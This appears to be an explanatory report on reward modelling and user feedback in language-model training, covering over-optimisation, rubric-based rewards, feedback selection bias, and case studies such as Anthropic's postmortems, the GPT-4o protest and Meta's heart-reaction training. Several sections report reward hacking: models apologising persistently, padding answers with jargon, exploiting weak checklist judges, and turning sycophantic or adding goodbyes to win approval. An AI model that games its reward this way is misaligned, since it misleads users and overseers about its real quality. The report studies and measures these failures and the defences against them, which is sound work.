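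For tasks that no program can check, *DeepSeek-V4* describes training the same network both to answer and to grade answers against written rubrics. DeepSeek reports that this takes only a small, varied set of human annotations. People then only have to write or approve the rubrics and provide enough examples to calibrate the model's grading.

Constitutional AI, which uses one fixed list of principles for every request, was a forerunner of this approach. Newer methods write a separate checklist for each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) had a language model draft 7 to 20 items from a reference answer and label each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula for turning such a list into a reward:

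reward = weight earned / total weight

Each checklist item has a weight, which an answer earns by meeting a desirable item or avoiding an undesirable one. Suppose the checklist for the sourdough question gives 3 points each for the correct cause and the feeding advice, and 2 each for the mould warning and for not flattering the user. Answer A lacks only the warning, so it scores 8 out of 10. Answer B flatters the user and omits the feeding advice, so it scores 5.

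### How adding one reward weakens another

A developer who wants answers to be correct, pleasant and short has to combine several rewards, and usually adds them with weights. Consider two replies to someone who has shared a weak business plan. The frank one scores 1.0 on quality and 0.2 on how much users like it. The flattering one scores 0.8 and 1.0. The developer leaves quality at a weight of 1 and adds liking with a weight of *w*:

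frank = 1.0 + 0.2w

flattering = 0.8 + 1.0w

The two answers have equal totals at a weight of 0.25. The flattering answer has the higher total at any weight above that, and the frank answer at any weight below it. Reinforcement learning then magnifies the difference. The last column below shows the ideal solution for a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, with β at 0.05.

| Weight on liking | Frank total | Flattering total | Share of frank answers after training |
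|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 2% |

The quality reward has the same weight and accuracy in every row, but by the bottom row the model has almost stopped giving the better answer. When liking has a weight of 0.25, quality has four times the weight but no more influence, because the two answers differ by only 0.2 on quality and by 0.8 on liking. A reward's influence depends on how widely its scores vary between answers as well as on its weight, so a team that looks only at the weights can badly misjudge the balance. The same arithmetic applies to any approval signal a developer adds, including predicted heart reactions.

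The developer can avoid this by making one reward conditional on another. If liking counted only for answers that scored at least 0.9 on quality, the frank answer would win at any weight. NVIDIA does something similar for length. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes comparing every pair of sampled answers to a prompt, adjusting the resulting scores for length and adding a conciseness bonus that depends on quality. How well such a condition works depends on how accurately quality is measured.

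### Why does the score rise while quality falls?

Every reward model contains errors, and training favours answers that score well because of them. A developer checks the reward model on ordinary answers, then uses it to change which answers the model gives. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. An error that affects one answer in fifty hardly shows up in testing, but if that answer scores highest, training will make it common. Training so hard on an imperfect score that true quality gets worse is called over-optimisation.

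*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model learned this pattern and apologised persistently until the training run collapsed.

A small example, adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), reproduces the whole pattern. A model has three possible answers, with true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives each of the better two 49% of the time and the worst one 2% of the time. The worst one is a grovelling apology, and the reward is 60% true quality and 40% credit for apologising, so the three answers earn rewards of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so it looks sound in testing. The table shows how the ideal solution changes as the developer lowers β.

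| β | Share of apologies | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, most of the gain comes from choosing the best answer over the middling one. Once that gain is nearly used up, the remaining way for the model to raise its score is to apologise. The average reward keeps rising throughout, so a team that judged by average reward alone would pick the worst model in the table.

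### The 2022 experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this carefully. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each proxy. The experiment defined the quality of the language model's answers as their score from the gold model.

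The gold score rose and then fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used *d*, the square root of the KL from the starting model. With *a* standing for the early gain and *b* for the damage from the proxy's errors, the fitted formulas were

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The values of *a* and *b* differ between the two methods. If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.25, the gain from best-of-n would peak at a *d* of 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 148 samples, and fall to zero at a *d* of 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results well when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000.

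Larger proxy reward models and more data both gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its over-optimisation was no worse.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. They show that if the proxy score were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, quality would keep rising with optimisation, though by less than the proxy predicted.

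These experiments do not account for mistakes that annotators share, because the gold model was correct by definition. Comparing the proxy with the gold model could not reveal that a reward model had accurately learned people's preference for flattery.

### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and related methods over-optimise even though they have no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

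But quality doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a reward model that adds the same constant to every answer's correct score. This makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so optimising against it is harmless. Other imperfect rewards can make quality fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The effect depends on whether the errors favour the answers that training is moving towards.

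In practice, accuracy can start to fall immediately, even as the reward rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a GRPO run on legal questions in which the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The recorded KL was still below 0.01, so a small KL did not guarantee that accuracy would hold up. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

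Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much additional data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026) propose that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted closely and still held when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

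This growth is so slow that, if the rule held indefinitely, a developer who had gone from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would need about 1.2 billion to gain the same amount again. The theory also implies that the safe amount of optimisation, measured in KL, should grow only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify only a little more optimisation. The exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow, since a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a new one.

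Another problem with choosing a reward model is that the most accurate judge may not be the best one to train with. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reasoned before deciding with judges that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. But when each judge was used to train a story-writing model through online DPO, the verdict-only judges led to higher peak performance in seven of eight matched comparisons. Even among the reasoning judges, one saved partway through its training, at 79.2% accuracy, gave better training results than a later version at 82.3%. Making the judge larger helped, even when it was already bigger than the writer.

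The evidence for preferring verdict-only judges is fairly weak. The gold model that rated the stories was itself a verdict-only judge from the same model family, which Raychev and colleagues had trained on Reddit votes. When a different AI judge compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the one from the verdict-only side in 42, or about half. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side's best-rated model began with the same line, which a human reader would presumably have noticed. The more general warning, that accuracy on a fixed test is not enough to show how good a reward model is for training, agrees with several earlier studies that Raychev and colleagues cite.

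### Checklists can fail too

Scoring answers against a checklist of explicit items makes a reward easier to inspect, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that models exploit checklists too. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak AI judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) to apply the checklists. A panel of three leading models checked the results.

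With the weak judge, the training reward climbed while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the share of items newly credited by this judge that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, treated implied claims as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim.

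The checklists also left out things that mattered, and a better judge did not fix that. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklists, but preferred the model from before training on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness dropped by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

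The likely reason is that about 90% of the checklist weight rewarded including something, while under 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. Listing ten facts a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way an answer can mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would fix this, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

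### Defences in use

Developers can limit how far training goes, for example with a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping early. For a given distance from the starting model, it raised the proxy's score but did not improve the gold score. A penalty can also be too strict. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the weakest of five penalties led to the best gold rating, and the strongest kept the rating well below that. A developer therefore needs some other measure of quality to know when to stop.

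That measure can come from people or from a stronger judge that isn't used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper warning sign. The model writes answers with the checklist, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write them without it. This gap narrows while the model is learning to meet the checklist's criteria. In all four main runs, the best point by this measure was within 100 training steps of the best point according to the panel, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end.

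Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons is another defence, because the new answers include any ways of exploiting the reward model that the language model has just learned. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into *k* such rounds should add b × d × ln k to the gain, if *a* and *b* stay the same throughout. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes less encouraging later work by Wolf and colleagues, in which retraining slowed over-optimisation but each round helped less than the one before.

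Developers can also make the reward harder to exploit. Using several judges helps when their mistakes differ, but much less when they all share a fault. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a group of judges as the training signal. Robust optimisation treats the reward model as uncertain and favours answers that would still do well if its scores were somewhat wrong.

Some teams have avoided learned rewards where they could. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model it described in 2025, with fixed rules that checked accuracy and format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. For tasks without a checkable answer, DeepSeek has since turned to its rubric-guided judge, whose scoring it calls "highly robust". Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest testing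 such a judge on answers from late in training, with graders who haven't seen the rubric.

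## What do thumbs, reactions and complaints say about quality?

After a model is released, developers collect users' judgements of its work on real tasks as thumbs, emoji reactions, bug reports and complaints. The total mixes two separate measurements, so it can't be read as a score for quality. Feedback volume is how many ratings, reactions or reports a model receives, best stated as a share of its answers. Feedback polarity is the balance of positive and negative feedback, usually stated as the share of ratings that are positive. A count of 2,000 thumbs-down in a week is not enough to calculate either share, because it leaves out the number of answers and the number of thumbs-up.

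Users rarely click thumbs up or down. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an AI assistant for software developers, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, but those ratings fell in 2% of conversations. The choice between these two rates matters because a new model may take more turns to finish the same job, so negative ratings could rise per conversation while falling per turn. With only 200 ratings, the estimated share that are positive also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, even if the people who click are typical of all users, which they usually aren't.

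### Who bothers to click?

Suppose a model gives a million answers and 90% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate 0.5% of the time, which produces 4,500 thumbs-up. Dissatisfied users have more reason to click and rate 2% of the time, which produces 2,000 thumbs-down. The ratings come out only 69% positive. In general,

odds of a positive rating = odds of a satisfying answer × (rating rate when satisfied / rating rate when dissatisfied)

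Here the true odds of satisfaction are 9 to 1, but satisfied users click a quarter as often as dissatisfied ones, so the odds among the ratings are 2.25 to 1, or 69% positive. Anyone who sees only the 69% has to guess the ratio of the two groups' click rates. The model satisfies users 69% of the time if both groups click equally often, 90% if dissatisfied users click four times as often, and 96% if they click ten times as often.

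If the developer then makes the button more visible and both groups click twice as often, volume doubles from 0.65% to 1.3% of answers. Polarity stays at 69% and quality hasn't changed, but someone who counts only thumbs-down will see them rise from 2,000 to 4,000.

The bias can be larger than in this example. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose quality was estimated at 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. In the simple model above, dissatisfied users would have to click between nine and ten times as often as satisfied ones to produce that gap.

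Self-selection can favour positive feedback as well as negative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude, warns that users may be more likely to rate exchanges that are notably helpful or notably problematic. People also click for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer. Meta, for example, found a link between heart reactions and goodbyes.

The share of ratings that are positive can still show a trend if users' clicking habits don't change. In the example, a fall in satisfaction from 90% to 85% would lower the positive share from 69% to 59%, which is the right direction but exaggerates the drop.

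### When the mix of users changes

Polarity can also rise while a model gets worse at every use that people rate. For example, suppose a chatbot's ratings come from coding and companionship, and companionship gets more positive ratings. If companionship's share of the ratings grows enough, overall polarity rises even as users become less satisfied with both.

| | Coding | Companionship | All ratings |
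|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings, before | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Positive, before | 60% | 90% | 66% |
| Share of ratings, after | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Positive, after | 58% | 88% | 73% |

The total gains seven points even though each kind of use has lost two, because people rate companionship more generously and it now makes up a larger share of use. A developer can remove this effect by applying the new scores to the old mix, which gives 0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 88%, or 64%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* builds on a general form of this method called post-stratification. The analyst divides interactions into similar groups, estimates quality in each, and averages the results using each group's true share of all interactions. This corrects for differences in how often groups rate, but within a group, unhappy coders may still rate more often than happy ones.

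Users' reactions to ChatGPT vary with what they use it for. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a study in which software classified users' follow-up messages as good or bad. Good messages outnumbered bad ones by about 7 to 1 (88% positive) in conversations about self-expression, but only about 2 to 1 (67%) in technical help. A shift towards self-expression would therefore raise ChatGPT's overall share of positive messages even if no answer improved.

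### How many answers does it take to notice a change?

Rare signals need very large samples. Suppose users complain about 0.1% of answers from the current model, and a developer wants an A/B test that can detect a 10% relative rise, to 0.11%. The usual formula for the number of answers needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two complaint rates, and the factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The formula gives roughly 1.6 million per group. At that size, the developer expects about 1,600 complaints in one group and 1,760 in the other. The difference of 160 is just under three times the typical difference due to chance alone, which is about 58.

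Detecting a rise half as large requires a sample roughly four times as large. Rarer signals also require larger samples. For a problem that users report once in 100,000 answers, detecting a 10% rise takes about 165 million answers per group.

These figures assume that answers are independent, which is optimistic because one annoyed user can complain repeatedly. If each user receives *m* answers and the correlation between outcomes for the same user is ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 21 answers per user and a correlation of only 0.05, the required sample doubles. Counting the users who complained at least once avoids most of this problem, but it doesn't distinguish users who had one bad answer from those who had twenty.

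### Feedback inside the conversation

People who never click a rating button still react to answers by rephrasing the question, correcting a mistake, asking for what was missing or saying thanks. Estimates of how common this feedback is depend heavily on what researchers count.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to search for feedback in 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. It looked for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude and praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision, and found feedback in 12.8% of conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification as feedback. Feedback appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages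 from the fifth onwards.

The balance of positive and negative feedback varies just as much. In *WildFeedback*, conversations with signs of dissatisfaction outnumbered those with signs of satisfaction by 2.5 to 1. In the ChatGPT study that eDiscovery Today summarises, positive follow-ups outnumbered negative ones by more than 4 to 1 in mid-2025. Models had improved in between, but the two studies also drew on different users and used different definitions, so the gap can't be attributed to better models. The ChatGPT figure is also unreliable because, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, human annotators barely agreed with one another about the quality of an interaction (a kappa of 0.13) when the researchers validated their classifier.

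Praise in conversation can even be a misleading sign of quality. Liu and colleagues also studied LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a site where people test models. The prompts that led to praise there were of lower quality than average. Many were attempts to get round the model's safety rules, and the users praised the model for complying.

### Which reactions are worth chasing?

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested the effect of selecting a chatbot's messages to get a particular reaction from users. They took 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, Meta's public research chatbot, and users' replies to them. For each signal, such as whether the user replied at all, they trained a classifier to predict it from the bot's message. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate messages at each turn, and the classifier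 picked one. Crowdworkers compared the chosen messages with the original bot's, and GPT-3.5 checked them for undesirable traits.

| Reaction the classifier aimed for | Lead over original bot, in points | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original bot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| Any reply | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of 20 words or more | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| A positive reply of 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% |
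| A joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

The lead is the percentage of comparisons the new version won minus the percentage it lost. Aiming for any reply at all made BlenderBot more provocative and no better liked, possibly because people keep typing when they argue. Aiming for long replies gave the biggest lead but also more unfriendly messages. Joy looks like the best target in the table, although Pang and colleagues note that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects. BlenderBot was a small social chatbot, and a user's joy is much weaker evidence that a tax calculation is right.

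### Does this feedback improve training?

Shi and colleagues built preference pairs from moments when WildChat users were dissatisfied. The answer that had annoyed the user became the rejected one. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want and wrote a better answer to match, which became the preferred one. The researchers trained three small open models on the resulting 20,281 pairs, and all three improved on standard tests. For example, the win rate of Microsoft's Phi-3 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, rose from 15.4% to 32.4%.

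User feedback probably accounts for less than half of that gain. Phi-3 reached 30.5% when the team trained it on pairs that GPT-4 had written and judged without any user feedback. User feedback added about two points in this comparison and more in some others, but in a few, training without it did slightly better.

Liu and colleagues got mixed results from a similar experiment. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had disliked, either using the user's complaint or from scratch, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, rewrites that used the complaint led to better scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but much worse scores on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed ones. One model scored 32 on WildBench after training on complaint-based rewrites and 52 after training on those written from scratch. Training the other model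 only to promote praised answers and suppress criticised ones left its WildBench score lower than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model follow explicit instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the AI judges instead. They planted errors in 2,000 good answers, such as changing a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. They asked two models to improve each answer, with and without a simulated user's complaint about the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error 96% of the time with the complaint and 86% without. The figures for the smaller Qwen3-8B were 78% and 43%. Yet when a stronger Gemini model compared Gemini 3 Flash's two revisions, it more often chose the one written without the complaint.

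The team then looked only at cases where the error was fixed with feedback but not without it. The judge picked the corrected answer in just 55% of them. It tended to miss the errors that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't find unaided, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues report that it favoured changes of style over changes of substance. They found the same pattern in 1,000 real conversations, where feedback raised the share of complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. Those figures are less reliable because another AI judge decided whether each revision had resolved the complaint, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors).

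The planted errors are good evidence that complaints contain information a model lacks. Liu and colleagues may therefore have underestimated the value of feedback, since AI judges scored their tests too. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so we don't yet know whether the benefit would remain after training.

They also found that telling the model only that something was wrong, which is all a thumbs-down conveys, raised the rate of fixes by 3 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller. When they ran an AI filter on negative feedback from real conversations, it classified only 48% as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. Much of the rest was personal, such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and then saying it should be vegan. A developer who counts every negative message as a failure will overstate how often the model got something wrong.

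Some researchers have also recorded behaviour that users don't think of as feedback. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used webcams to follow their gaze as they read answers. These data raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 55% to 64%. That accuracy is still modest, and few users would welcome gaze tracking.

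### What complaints caught and tests missed

In August 2025, users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the reports to three bugs in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third, in software for Google's TPU chips, sometimes removed the most probable next piece of text from the model's options.

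The routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on 5 August. From 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to tell from normal variation. To see why, suppose users complain about 0.1% of ordinary answers and 1% of misrouted ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall complaint rate rises only to 0.107%, and detecting that reliably takes over three million answers in each group being compared. With 16% misrouted, the rate rises to 0.244%, and about 13,000 answers per group are enough.

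The averages also didn't show that the bug affected some users much more than others. Once the system had sent a request to the wrong server, it tended to send that user's follow-ups there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic's tests missed these bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still passes the benchmark. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August because the complaints had grown more frequent and persisted, and specific examples from users helped it isolate the causes. It has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live service,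 where routing errors can show up.

Something similar happened to Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that affected different parts of the traffic on different schedules, so their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

| Change | What went wrong for users | Why tests didn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|
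| 4 March: Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Claude Code felt less intelligent | Tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and Anthropic accepted the trade |
| 26 March: a bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool, and probably usage limits that ran out faster | It arose only in sessions left idle, and unrelated experiments hid it from staff |
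| 16 April: a new instruction told Claude to keep its messages short | Worse code | Weeks of testing showed no drop; a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one test |

Anthropic says users made it possible to find and fix the problems by filing reports through the tool's feedback command or posting examples that engineers could reproduce. Even so, the company took over a week to find and confirm the cause of the memory bug. It now plans to have more staff use exactly the version the public gets.

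The lower reasoning effort was a different kind of problem, because Anthropic had measured the loss beforehand. The company learned from complaints that users minded the loss more than it had expected, which no benchmark could have shown.

Specific complaints are more useful for diagnosis than loud ones. Fortune (2026) reported that customers had cancelled subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Reports like these give a company reason to investigate. An engineer would have known where to look if a user had described leaving a session open over lunch and finding that Claude had forgotten why it had made an edit.

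### The protest over GPT-4o

Complaints can also surge when a model hasn't become worse overall. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from the first nine days. They came from only 381 accounts, so the number of posts greatly overstates the number of people. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work, with some overlap. Many objected to losing the choice, and one person wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

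That grievance would have applied even if GPT-5 had been better at everything. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified a much larger collection of about 57,000 posts by main theme. Around a fifth were about organising the protest, or about users' rights and AI governance.

Blind comparisons found a much smaller difference than the protest suggested. Surge AI, the data supplier, paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations on personal subjects with both models, without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with the rest tied. Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but if people had no preference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. On an informal blind-voting site, a slight majority of those who posted their results favoured GPT-5, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind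 test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o*.

The users who protested were responding to a real difference between the models. Surge AI's evaluators found GPT-4o less robotic than GPT-5, and they flagged it for sycophancy 9% of the time, against 2% for GPT-5. Some users had liked what OpenAI was trying to reduce. Willison (2025) quotes a post from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explaining that the system that picks a model for each question had also broken for part of the day before, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Early complaints therefore reflected a technical failure, a real change of tone and the loss of a familiar product.

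In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times with each of three models, and an AI judge gave all three almost the same average for empathy, between 8.7 and 8.8 out of 10. The newer models were better at spotting a crisis and worse at avoiding unsafe advice. The similar empathy scores are weak evidence that the users were wrong. The newest model tested was GPT-5-mini, not the full GPT-5, and scores so near the maximum leave little room for a difference. The judge's definition of empathy may also leave out the chatty warmth that people missed.

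OpenAI treated the complaints as information about preferences. When it announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT, OpenAI (2026) said the feedback had shaped the personality of later models and led to controls for warmth and enthusiasm. By then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users and most people use ChatGPT free. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported another backlash before the retirement took effect in February. A small group can care intensely about a model that few others still use, so the volume of complaints reflects how strongly people feel as well as how many of them there are.

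### Reading volume and polarity together

The table returns to the model that gave a million answers and changes one thing at a time.

| What changed | Positive | Negative | Volume | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,500 | 2,000 | 0.65% | 69% |
| The button became more visible | 9,000 | 4,000 | 1.30% | 69% |
| Satisfaction fell from 90% to 80% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.80% | 50% |
| Dissatisfied users became half as likely to click | 4,500 | 1,000 | 0.55% | 82% |
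| Satisfied users became twice as likely to click | 9,000 | 2,000 | 1.10% | 82% |

Negatives double in two of these cases, but answers get worse in only one. So when negatives rise, it helps to check whether positives rose too. If they didn't, the timing and location of the complaints help to narrow down the cause. A jump that starts on the day of a software change, or affects one platform and not another, suggests a fault. Complaints that mostly ask for the old version back may be about habit or choice, although the GPT-5 launch shows that a fault can also cause some of them.

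Little negative feedback may mean that users are happy, but they may also have stopped giving feedback, as in the fourth case, or cancelled. A developer can check for this by comparing the same users' rating habits over time and counting how many users have left.

Silence is by far the most common response, and it can follow a good answer or a bad one. In the starting case, 98,000 of the 100,000 unsatisfying answers receive no rating. Users also can't object to an error they haven't noticed. Leaving a setting alone doesn't mean that people like it either, since most Claude Code users stayed on medium effort even after Anthropic added notices about how to change it. The most direct remedy is to have people check a random sample of all answers, rated or not.

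A sudden surge of praise deserves the same suspicion as a surge of complaints. In the last case, polarity rises by 13 points because satisfied users are more eager to click, while the share of satisfying answers stays the same. A warmer tone could cause this, as could a new prompt that asks for a rating just after the user says thanks. Before concluding that the model has improved, a developer can have people who didn't write the prompts grade old and new answers for accuracy without knowing which model wrote them. If the new answers are no more accurate, users are probably responding to something other than accuracy.

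## What happens when a model is trained to win approval?

Annotators follow a developer's guidelines, but a chatbot's users may care about other things. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's study of heart reactions, gives this as its main argument for training on users' own signals. The study is unusually complete because it covers every step from choosing a signal to testing the trained models on live users.

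### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, and they do this to about 0.1% of messages. Meta preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts had the strongest link with retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after starting. An increase of ten percentage points in a user's rate of hearts on the first day went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These effects are small, since if half of new users would stay anyway, 8% higher odds would raise that to 52%. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, but it couldn't show whether the link came from better answers or from keener users, who may click more and also stay longer.

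Meta then trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them answers that had received a heart. The model scored an answer with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. Users give hearts to single answers rather than choosing between two, but a side experiment suggested that this matters little, since training on single labelled answers made a reward model only about 3% less accurate than training on pairs. More seriously, the heart model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to refusals, including appropriate ones, because people rarely heart a refusal. Filtering those cases out of the data barely helped, so Meta relied on a separate safety reward to address the problem.

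The 0.95 correlation between predicted and real reaction rates came from ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to raise the heart model's score. It is therefore weaker evidence that the predictions would be accurate for versions that Meta does train to raise that score.

For the live test, Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and only the weight on hearts differed. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

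| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The answers stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks.

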